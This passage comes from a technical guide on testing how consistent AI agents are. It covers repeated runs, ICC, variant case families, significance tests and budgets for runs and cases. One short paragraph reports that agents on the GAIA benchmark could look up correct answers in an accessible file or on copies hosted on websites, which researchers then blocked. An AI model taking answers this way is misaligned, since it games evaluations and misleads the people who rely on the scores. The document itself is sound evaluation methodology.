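| 3 | 26 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 9% | 19% |

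On the hardest level, GPT-5 had twice GPT-4o's ICC but also twice as many disagreements between runs. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of its answers right. Its runs mostly agreed because they failed on nearly every question, which also left little variation between questions and kept its ICC low. GPT-5 got 44.2% right, doing well on some questions and badly on others, which raised the between-question variance by more than the within-question variance. GPT-5 clearly improved on both measures only on the easiest level.

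GPT-5 is therefore more consistent than GPT-4o in one sense but not in another. One run of GPT-5 is better evidence of which of the hardest questions the model can answer than one run of GPT-4o is. But a user who asked one of those questions twice would get one right answer and one wrong one more often from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an accuracy gain only if ICC also rises. On the hardest level, someone following that rule would have approved a new agent that reverses twice as often as the old one. They also recommend reporting the within-question variance, which would reveal the problem.

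ICC is safer for comparing agents with the same accuracy on the same questions, because their total variance is then equal and a lower ICC can only come from more variation between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two agents that are both 73% accurate, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs on the same question would disagree about 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second.

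Using too few runs also makes ICC look higher. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.428 with two runs per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. With few runs, chance makes the questions' success rates look more different than they are. This adds about the within-case variance divided by K, the number of runs per question, to the estimated between-case variance. A tester can correct for this by subtracting that amount from the estimate.

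The hardest level has only 26 questions, so these results are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5's accuracy is 28% to 60%. A model judge, o4-mini, marked the answers. Mustahsan and colleagues did not check how consistently it marked them, so some of the disagreements could come from the judge.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on all 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the researchers left out 24 in which an earlier study had found errors.

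Each agent attempted each task five times. Reasoning models ran on their default settings, and the other models ran at temperature zero, which removes the ordinary randomness of word choice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

Their consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources. To score resource consistency, they divide the standard deviation of each resource (cost, running time or tool calls) by its mean, average these ratios to get v, and compute e^(−v). An agent whose standard deviation is half the mean for every resource scores 0.61. Consistency makes up a third of an overall reliability score. The other two thirds are predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and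 robustness to faults, changed formats and rewording.

Over about 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where the tools and possible actions are fixed, and hardly at all on GAIA, where agents search the open web. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Resource use also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

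Larger models were generally better at judging their own success and handling changed conditions, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Reasoning models were more reliable overall than other models, though not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeatedly failing the same tasks. The outcome score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of it. The average of several squares is never less than the square of their average, so an agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time can't score below (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or 0.44, while one that succeeds half the time can score 0. On Princeton's dashboard, the four most accurate agents have the four highest outcome scores, from 0.81 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent comes fifth with 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues noticed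 a similar effect within GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they kept failing them.

The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. According to the dashboard, the newer models are noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. A hospital or an employer therefore can't assume that a public benchmark score will hold for its own cases.

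Two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of what agents do, and on τ-bench a single task can change the average by up to 4 percentage points. The study used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and different software could change the results. While preparing the final version, the Princeton team found that agents could look up GAIA's correct answers, either in a file they could open or on websites that host copies. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common hosting sites. An agent that finds the answer online can look consistent without being able to do the task.

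One objection to measuring reliability is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give varied ideas. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. That is a fair answer for the individual scores, but the overall reliability score then has no fixed meaning across uses. In *New Paper*, they also concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments.

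Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They accept this for an agent that is always right, but point out that current agents are far from that, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They estimate that in high-stakes work without human review, reliability would stop mattering only once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that agents would reach full reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

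The objection is partly right where every case has a correct answer. If an agent's accuracy is a, two runs of the same case can differ in correctness in at most 2a(1 − a) of pairs, or about 2% at 99% accuracy and 0.2% at 99.9%. But this limit only helps if someone can measure accuracy. When an agent chooses between two similar job applicants, there may be no agreed right answer, and then the employer has to measure consistency directly.

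## Testing whether similar cases get similar answers

Case-to-case inconsistency occurs when an irrelevant detail changes the decision. Repeated runs of one case can't reveal it, so a tester builds a case family, which is a base case and changed versions of it. A neutral variant changes something that should not affect the decision, while a contrast variant changes something that should.

### Building a case family

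The tester starts with a base case that has a clear correct decision. Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle refund requests, and its policy is to refund any ticket that the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking. In the base case, a customer books at 09:00 on 3 March, cancels at 20:00 the same day and asks for a refund. The customer cancelled 11 hours after booking, so the agent should approve the refund.

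The tester then writes the variants, changing one thing at a time. If a variant both rewords the request and reorders the facts, the tester can't tell which change made the agent reverse its decision.

| Version | Change | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Approve |
| Neutral: rewording | "I'd like my money back" replaces "I request a refund" | Approve |
| Neutral: order of facts | The cancellation time comes before the booking time | Approve |
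| Neutral: typing errors | "I cancled my tiket" | Approve |
| Neutral: personal detail | The customer adds that she is a teacher | Approve |
| Neutral: data format | "8:00 PM" replaces "20:00" | Approve |
| Contrast: facts | The customer cancels at 20:00 on 4 March, after 35 hours | Refuse |
| Contrast: rule | The policy allows 10 hours instead of 24 | Refuse |

Language models can reword tasks quickly, but they sometimes change the meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each benchmark task, and two of their published examples are doubtful. In one, a traveller's "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", which an airline might treat as cabin luggage. The other task asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewording asked for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out which city the question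 meant.

Typing errors can also change a case. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, garbled software bug reports by altering characters at random. In one report, about how a web framework displays special characters, this deleted an ampersand from the requested output. An agent that had solved the original failed the garbled version, but the task was no longer quite the same. It is safer to misspell only ordinary words, leaving names, numbers and codes alone.

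Reformatting dates carries a similar risk. If the tester converts 2026-03-04 to the American 03/04/2026, a British reader will take it to mean 3 April instead of 4 March.

Irrelevant personal details are the hardest to label, because relevance depends on the question. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) asked a small model which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, adding either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". They treat the two questions as equivalent, but an adviser could reasonably mention a scholarship for women only when answering the second. They accept that medical guidance should vary with age, other illnesses or pregnancy, whereas a decision on loan eligibility should not depend on who asks.

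Several experts should independently decide every version before the test, without knowing which label the tester intended or what the agent decided. The tester should also shuffle the versions among other cases, so that the experts judge each one on its merits instead of looking for the changed sentence. The tester keeps a neutral variant in the family only if every expert gives it the same decision as the base case, and a contrast variant only if every expert changes the decision as intended.

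Dropping the disputed variants makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes close calls, where the agent is probably least consistent. So the tester should report how many variants the experts disputed, and can still use them to measure run-to-run variability, which needs no labels.

Raj and colleagues also recommend testing with changes that the agent will meet in real use. They give randomly renaming a program's variables as an example of an unrealistic change.

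### Why a family needs contrast variants

An agent that approves every refund passes every neutral test because it never changes its decision. It fails on contrast variants, where the correct decision is to refuse the refund.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes this kind of test, in which experts make small changes to an item that alter the correct answer. It distinguishes these changes from adversarial examples, which alter the input to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Neutral variants resemble adversarial examples, so the tester should write them before seeing the agent's decisions. A tester who keeps rewording a case until the agent slips will get a failure rate that is a poor estimate of how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

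Smaller changes make a stricter test. An agent that refuses a refund after 35 hours may be responding only to the change of day. A cancellation at 09:30 on 4 March, half an hour too late, tests whether the agent applies the limit. The variant with the 10-hour policy tests whether it uses the rule it was given or a more common one from its training data. Some families should also start from a refusal, so that the correct answer changes from refusal to refund as well as from refund to refusal.

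The tester can score a contrast variant by multiplying the agent's chance of being right on the base case by its chance of being right on the variant. The product is the probability that the agent gets both cases right when it runs once on each.

| Agent | Approves base case | Approves neutral variant | Approves contrast variant | Right on both base and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
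| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Applies the policy with some errors | 95% | 95% | 10% | 85.5% |

According to the work on contrast sets, a good score is only an upper bound on how well the agent separates the two kinds of case. Experts write only a handful of changes, and the agent may fail on others.

### Separating the effect of a variant from chance

Suppose an agent approves the base case with probability 0.9 and a neutral variant with probability 0.6. A tester who runs each version once will see different answers with probability 0.42. This is the sum of the probability that the agent approves only the base case (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) and the probability that it approves only the variant (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06).

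This figure alone doesn't show that the variant had any effect. An agent that approves both versions with probability 0.7 also gives them different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the change doesn't affect it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make the same objection to the common practice of querying a model once, changing the input and querying it again.

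Running each version repeatedly shows how often its answers differ by chance. For an agent that chooses the first of two answers with probability 0.9 in the base case and 0.6 in the variant, two runs of the base case differ 18% of the time and two runs of the variant 48%, an average of 33%. A run of the base case and a run of the variant differ 42% of the time, so the change to the case accounts for the remaining 9 percentage points.

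This excess always equals the squared difference between the two probabilities. Let p be the probability of approval on the base case and q the probability on the variant. Then

disagreement between versions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

average disagreement within versions = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = p + q − p² − q²

excess = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

Here the excess is 0.3², or 0.09. With more than two possible decisions, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences across all the decisions.

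Squaring the gap makes the effect look small. A gap of 0.3 means that the agent refuses 30 more customers in every 100 because of a change that should not matter, yet the excess is only 9 points. A gap of 0.1 gives an excess of 1 point. The tester should therefore also report the gap in probabilities, which is easier to explain.

Both the base case and the variant need repeated runs. Suppose the agent approves the base case half the time and the variant every time. Two runs of the base case disagree 50% of the time, and so do a base run and a variant run, so comparing these two rates shows no difference. With a base case approved half the time, the two rates would match whatever the agent did on the variant. Runs of the variant never disagree with each other, so including them lowers the average disagreement within versions to 25%, which is 25 points below the disagreement between versions.

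In a real test, the tester has only the observed counts. Suppose the agent approves 9 of 10 runs of the base case and 6 of 10 runs of the variant. Of the 100 pairs with one run of each version, 42 disagree. Of the 45 pairs within each version, 9 disagree for the base case (20%) and 24 for the variant (53.3%). These two rates average 36.7%, which leaves an excess of 5.3 percentage points between versions.

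Squaring the observed gap of 0.3 would give 9 points, but this estimate has the same upward bias as the Princeton score for repeated runs. Counting the pairs that disagree avoids the bias here too, as long as the tester keeps negative estimates when averaging over variants.

A permutation test shows whether chance could plausibly have produced a gap like this. The tester pools the 20 decisions, splits them at random into two groups of ten and records the difference in approvals between the groups. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. For 9 approvals against 6, it is 0.30, so a gap of 30 percentage points in ten runs of each version is weak evidence of an effect on that one case.

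Rauba and colleagues use this test for free text. They score how similar two outputs are in meaning, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should get a high score. They then compare the similarities among base outputs with those between base and variant outputs. The test repeatedly shuffles the outputs and recalculates the similarities after each shuffle. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be wrong because similarities that share an output are not independent.

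Their comparison leaves out the similarities among the variant's own outputs, so with yes-or-no codes it would miss the effect in the example where the agent approves the base case half the time. A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that the agent treats the two versions the same. It means only that the test found no difference using its similarity measure.

Testing many variants also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 neutral variants and a significance threshold of 5%, about one will appear to have an effect even if none does. Rauba and colleagues' method allows a correction for this.

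### The formal rule and its limit

The idea that an agent should have the same probabilities on equivalent cases has a precedent in research on fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle of treating similar people similarly into a formal rule:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities that person x receives each possible decision. D measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance d(x, y) is how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the task, with 0 meaning that they are equivalent. The rule therefore requires that the difference in their treatment be no larger than the relevant difference between them.

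One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the refund agent, D is ½(|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|), or 0.3. The experts judged the base case and the neutral variant equivalent, so d is 0 and the agent breaks the rule.

Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure that uses the largest ratio between the two cases' probabilities of the same decision. The refund agent is 1.5 times as likely to approve the base case as the variant, but four times as likely to refuse the variant as the base case, so the measure uses the ratio of four. Ratios are useful for rare decisions. If refusals rise from 1% to 4%, the difference is only 0.03, but four times as many customers are refused.

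An agent that tosses a coin for every customer satisfies the rule, since everyone has the same probabilities. So does an agent that refuses everyone. The rule constrains probabilities, not outcomes, so two identical customers can still receive opposite decisions half the time under the coin toss. Dwork and colleagues recognise that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the rule, so they also require the method to have the lowest expected loss among those that obey it. The loss might be the cost of wrong decisions.

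Contrast variants and repeated runs let a consistency test detect problems that comparing neutral variants alone would not reveal. An agent that decides by coin toss changes its answer no more often between neutral variants than between repeated runs of the same case. But it gets both the base case and a contrast variant right only 25% of the time, and its repeated runs disagree half the time.

It is harder to decide how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues call access to the distance measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, though it acknowledges that a sample can't guarantee fairness for every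 pair. A case family requires even less from the experts, who only have to decide each version, but the test covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

### The Princeton rewording score

Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to rewording by comparing accuracy:

rewording score = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks, with a maximum of 1

This shows how much accuracy an agent loses when users phrase their requests differently, but changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in any comparison of accuracy. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

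| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before rewording | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before rewording | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the score is a perfect 1, even though 20 of the 100 results changed. Like the outcome consistency score, this score also misses any change from one wrong answer to another.

The cap of 1 hides some changes too. An agent whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% after rewording gets the same score as one whose accuracy doesn't change, although the first agent's results clearly depend on the wording. The cap also biases the average score slightly downward. Even if rewording has no effect, chance will push the measured ratio above 1 in some tests and below 1 in others. The cap lowers the values above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average falls below 1.

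A tester who cares about individual people should therefore count the changes in both directions and subtract those that occur between repeated runs of the same wording. If repeated runs of each version also disagreed on 20% of tasks, the table above would not be evidence that wording mattered.

Despite these limits, the score shows large differences between models. Rabanser and colleagues reworded tasks to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on the airline tasks of τ-bench, but several models' accuracy dropped sharply on GAIA's general research questions. The newest models generally did modestly better than earlier ones.

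Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference between the benchmarks comes from the range of possible actions. An airline agent has only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading often still leads to the same booking. An agent on the open web may begin a completely different search and move further from the answer with each step. This explanation fits how early differences between runs grow, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

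Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats much better than rewording. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive and warn that they tested only a limited range of such changes.

### The U-statistic approach

Raj and colleagues score a whole case family at once. They compare every output with every other output, whether it comes from the base case or a variant, and average the similarities:

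U = sum of similarities over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic. When the tester compares decision codes, U is the pairwise agreement from the previous section, calculated across versions as well as runs. Suppose the agent runs once on a base case and once on each of four neutral variants, and approves four of the five. Six of the ten pairs match, so U is 0.6. The tester then averages U over all the families.

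The score U has the right expected value if the variants leave the agent's probabilities unchanged, which Raj and colleagues assume. But a consistency test is meant to check that assumption. If it is false, U mixes the effect of the variants with run-to-run variability. With one run of the base case and one of a neutral variant, U has an expected value of 0.58 for an agent that approves the base case with probability 0.9 and the variant with probability 0.6. It has the same expected value for an agent that approves both with probability 0.7.

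Raj and colleagues also provide a significance test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. The test adds little when the measure is whether decisions match, because a single disagreement already proves that the agent isn't perfectly consistent. If there are no disagreements, the test can't be calculated. Its formula divides the average shortfall from 1 by the variation between families, and both are zero because every family scores exactly 1. The average score with a margin of error, which Raj and colleagues also show how to calculate, is more informative.

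Their method for trajectories does separate the two sources of variation. It uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = similarity among base runs + similarity among variant runs − 2 × similarity between base and variant runs

where each similarity is an average over pairs of different runs. A tester can apply the same formula to decisions. For the agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it gives 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18. This is twice the excess disagreement of 0.09. For the agent with a probability of 0.7 on both versions, it gives zero.

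Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, two programs for running coding agents. The experiments covered software repair, database work and calls to software functions. The researchers ran each version of a task three times and recorded pass-or-fail results. Agreement across versions was mostly 0.75 to 0.90 when only the wording changed, and it fell further when the task's environment changed.

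One such change moved the bug report from the instructions to a separate issue tracker. Kimi-K2's accuracy was 25.3%, with a large standard error of 16.5 points, and its agreement across versions was 0.605. It used a similar mix of actions to the original runs (0.931, where 1 is identical), but the order of those actions was much less similar (0.549). This variant is less neutral than a rewording because the agent has to retrieve the report before it can start.

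Kimi-K2's accuracy on function calls fell to 0.1% when the required output format was changed from JSON to XML, both common data formats. The model wrote invalid XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, but the same calls worked in JSON. A tester should record such a result as "no decision", since the agent may have chosen the right action but failed to write it in valid XML.

Raj and colleagues also reworded 50 repair tasks up to ten times in succession, and accuracy declined gradually as the rewordings accumulated. The agent may have been sensitive to unfamiliar phrasing, or the meaning may have drifted a little with each pass. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to check whether a rewording preserves the meaning, and that they rely on careful design to ensure it. Blind expert labels on the tenth version would help show which explanation is right.

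## How many runs and cases a test needs

A tester with a fixed budget can run many cases a few times each, or a few cases many times each. Running many cases a few times each works best for estimating an average, such as the share of patients an agent triages correctly. But the tester has to run a particular case many times to find out whether the agent is stable on it.

### Estimating an average

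An average varies from test to test for two reasons. Another sample of cases might have been easier or harder, and the same cases might have gone differently on another run. For n cases with T runs each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as

Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the between-case variance and σ_w² the within-case variance, the two quantities that make up the ICC. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra cases reduce both. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average tends to be from the true one.

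Suppose a hospital can afford 400 runs of a triage agent, and the between-case variance is 0.15 and the within-case variance 0.05.

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.123 |

Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when the variance between cases is five times the variance within cases. Running 100 cases 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 cases 40 times each.

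Even unlimited repeats remove only the variance between runs of the same case. Going from one run per case to infinitely many multiplies the standard error by the square root of the ICC, the share of total variance that comes from differences between cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by 23% at an ICC of 0.59, but by only 2.5% at 0.95. Running four times as many cases would halve the standard error.

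These comparisons count only runs, but cases cost money too, especially when experts have to label them. If each case costs c and each run costs r, the best number of runs per case is

T = √((c ÷ r) × (σ_w² ÷ σ_b²))

If labels cost $50 a case and runs cost $0.50 each, the hospital should run each case about six times (√(100 × 1/3) = 5.8). Whatever the costs, a consistency test needs at least two runs of every case, because a single run can't show a reversal.

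### Getting the error bars right

Repeated runs of one case partly duplicate each other, and counting them as independent results is a common mistake. In the hospital's example, 100 cases with 4 runs each are worth only about 123 independent runs, calculated as 400 ÷ (1 + (T − 1) × ICC), where T is the 4 runs per case and the ICC is 0.75. The correct standard error is 0.040, which gives a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of √(0.20 ÷ 400), or 0.022, and an interval of about ±4 points.

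Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the formula for independent runs. For GPT-5 on the hardest level of GAIA, with 26 questions run 64 times each, the formula would give an interval of ±2.4 points around the accuracy of 44.2%. But they report an interval of about ±16 points, which fits the spread between questions.

The simplest correct way to calculate the standard error is to average the runs of each case, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by √n, where n is the number of cases. A tester who uses a bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing the data many times, should redraw whole cases with all their runs.

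The independent formula can also overestimate the error when the tester cares only about the cases in the test, for example when checking whether a software update changed the results on a fixed set. The choice of cases then adds no uncertainty, so only the second term of the variance counts.

| What the tester wants to know | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average on these same 100 cases | σ_w²/(nT) | 0.011 |
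| Average on new cases of the same kind | σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT) | 0.040 |
| Neither (runs treated as independent) | (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nT) | 0.022 |

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a test in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. The formula for independent runs gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points for one session, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 had mixed results. For new tasks of the same kind, the same variances imply a standard error of about 3 points.

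*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all similar questions. A hospital that wants to know how an agent will treat future patients needs an estimate of generalized accuracy.

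The report also tests a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. On data from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about logical arguments. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both sets. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Adding runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic set, while adding questions would improve it more for the table set.

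When comparing two agents, the tester should give both the same cases. Suppose each agent runs once on 100 cases, and agent A gets 80 right and agent B 70. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. But suppose only A was right on 15 cases and only B on 5. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses just these 20 cases:

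(|15 − 5| − 1)² ÷ (15 + 5) = 4.05

This statistic is slightly above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Cases where both agents were right or both were wrong no longer add noise. With several runs per case, the tester can instead calculate the difference between the agents' averages on each case and the standard error of those differences.

Intervals of ±1.96 standard errors become unreliable when there are few cases, a result that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* credits to Bowyer and colleagues. An exact or simulation-based method is safer for a test of 20 or 30 cases.

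### Noise in 60,000 coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies from run to run. They combined three open models with two sets of surrounding software and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points from noise alone. All the runs used the same 500 tasks, so this spread doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing those tasks.

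The scores were no more consistent at temperature zero. Their standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and no combination had a smaller standard deviation than at its model's recommended temperature. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is uncertain by about a quarter, so this isn't good evidence that temperature zero makes scores noisier. Setting the temperature to zero also reduced one agent's accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%.

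A model's average score can stay fairly steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. The model DeepSWE-preview, running in software called R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4%, and its ten scores ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%. Its pass^5, the chance that five runs of a task all succeed, was only 15.5%, while the chance that at least one succeeds was 52.9%. Five runs would therefore include both a success and a failure on 37.4% of tasks, the difference between those two figures. For Devstral-2, a stronger model that averaged 63.5% in the other software, this share was still 27.1%.

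Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. For a standard deviation of σ and a true difference of d between two agents, the number of runs per agent is about

15.7 × σ² ÷ d²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them at the 5% significance level. A 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point difference would take 36,000 attempts across the two agents.

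### Finding out whether one case is stable

Suppose a triage agent rates a certain patient "urgent" in 90% of runs and "routine" in the other 10%. Five runs will all give "urgent" 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a five-run test will usually fail to reveal the inconsistency. For a 95% chance of seeing "routine" at least once, the tester needs 29 runs.

| True share of the rarer decision | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
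|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The same calculation applies when an agent never fails in n runs. The highest failure rate f compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, f is about 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. For small n, 3/n overestimates f. The exact formula shows that after five identical decisions, the agent could still decide differently in up to 45% of runs.

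The conclusions a tester can draw from those 300 runs depend on how they are divided among cases. If one case passes all 300 runs, its failure rate is probably below 1%, but the tester learns little about other cases. If 300 randomly chosen cases pass one run each, the average failure rate across such cases is probably below 1%, although the agent could still fail every time on a few of them. Running ten cases 30 times each gives better evidence about new cases than running a single case 300 times, but the evidence is still weak. If the agent always failed on a tenth of all cases, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time.

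Running each case many times makes sense when the tester has to confirm that particular cases are stable, such as a list of dangerous symptoms. To collect examples of instability from a large supply of cases, it is quicker to run more cases fewer times each. Suppose a tenth of cases have a 90–10 split like the one above and the rest are perfectly stable. With 1,000 runs, a tester who ran 500 cases twice each would find about 9 of the 50 unstable ones. Running 34 cases 29 times each would find only about 3, but those would be nearly all the unstable cases in that sample. A sensible compromise is to run a broad set of cases a few times, then add runs to the cases that disagreed and to those where a mistake would do the most harm.

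Testing whether a neutral variant changes the decision on a single case also takes many runs. If the agent approves the base case in 90% of runs and the variant in 60%, the tester needs about 32 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the variant's rate is 80%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each. To estimate the average effect of a type of change, it is more efficient to use many case families, running each version at least twice so that the tester can subtract the disagreement that occurs by chance.

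### Runs needed to estimate ICC

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels, which they describe as structured tasks, but took at least 32 runs on the hardest level.

The ICC probably settles this slowly mostly because too few runs bias it upward. On the hardest level, that bias alone predicts GPT-4o's reported ICC at 4, 8 and 16 runs to within about 0.02. A tester who subtracts the bias can get a fair estimate from far fewer runs, although it will be less precise.

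The number of questions also limits precision. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for the ICC. With 26 questions and a true ICC of 0.3, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.08 for eight runs per question and 0.06 for unlimited runs. Reaching 0.03 would take nearly 190 questions with eight runs each, and about 100 even with unlimited runs.

### Generalizability theory

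Real tests have more than two sources of variation. The wording of a case can affect the decision, and so can the choice of judge. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, estimates how much of the total variance comes from each source. The tester then uses these estimates to predict how much more reliable the test would be with more runs, cases, wordings or judges, a calculation called a decision study or D-study.

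For example, suppose a tester wants an agent's average score over n cases, with w wordings of each case, r runs of each wording and J judges who score every output. Ignoring smaller terms, the variance of the average is

Var = σ²(cases)/n + σ²(wordings)/(nw) + σ²(runs)/(nwr) + σ²(judges)/J

The judges' term doesn't contain n, because a strict judge marks down every case in the test.

The tester estimates the variances in a pilot. Repeated runs of the same wording show how much runs vary. The averages for different wordings of a case vary because of both the wordings and the runs, so the tester subtracts the part due to runs to get the variance between wordings. A similar subtraction gives the variance between cases. Comparing the judges' average scores on the same outputs gives the variance between judges.

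Suppose the pilot gives variances of 0.10 for cases, 0.04 for wordings, 0.05 for runs and 0.001 for judges. The planned test has 100 cases, two wordings of each, two runs of each wording and one judge.

| Design | Agent runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Planned test | 400 | 4.82 |
| Four runs of each wording | 800 | 4.76 |
| Four wordings of each case | 800 | 4.65 |
| Two judges | 400 | 4.27 |
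| 200 cases | 800 | 4.08 |

Doubling the runs barely reduces the standard error here. Adding a second judge reduces it more and only requires scoring the same outputs again. With one judge, the standard error cannot fall below 3.2 percentage points, the square root of 0.001, however many cases the test includes.

If the same judge scores two agents, the judge's general strictness cancels out of the comparison, but any preference for one agent's style does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only more judges can reduce this error, and gives the smallest detectable difference between two systems as 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of each system's score. If judges' preferences contribute a variance of 0.0004, a test with one judge can't establish a difference smaller than 5.5 points, even with unlimited cases. Four judges reduce the limit to 2.8 points. A true difference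 exactly at the limit would reach significance only about half the time, so a careful tester should leave a margin.

### What the 2026 studies found

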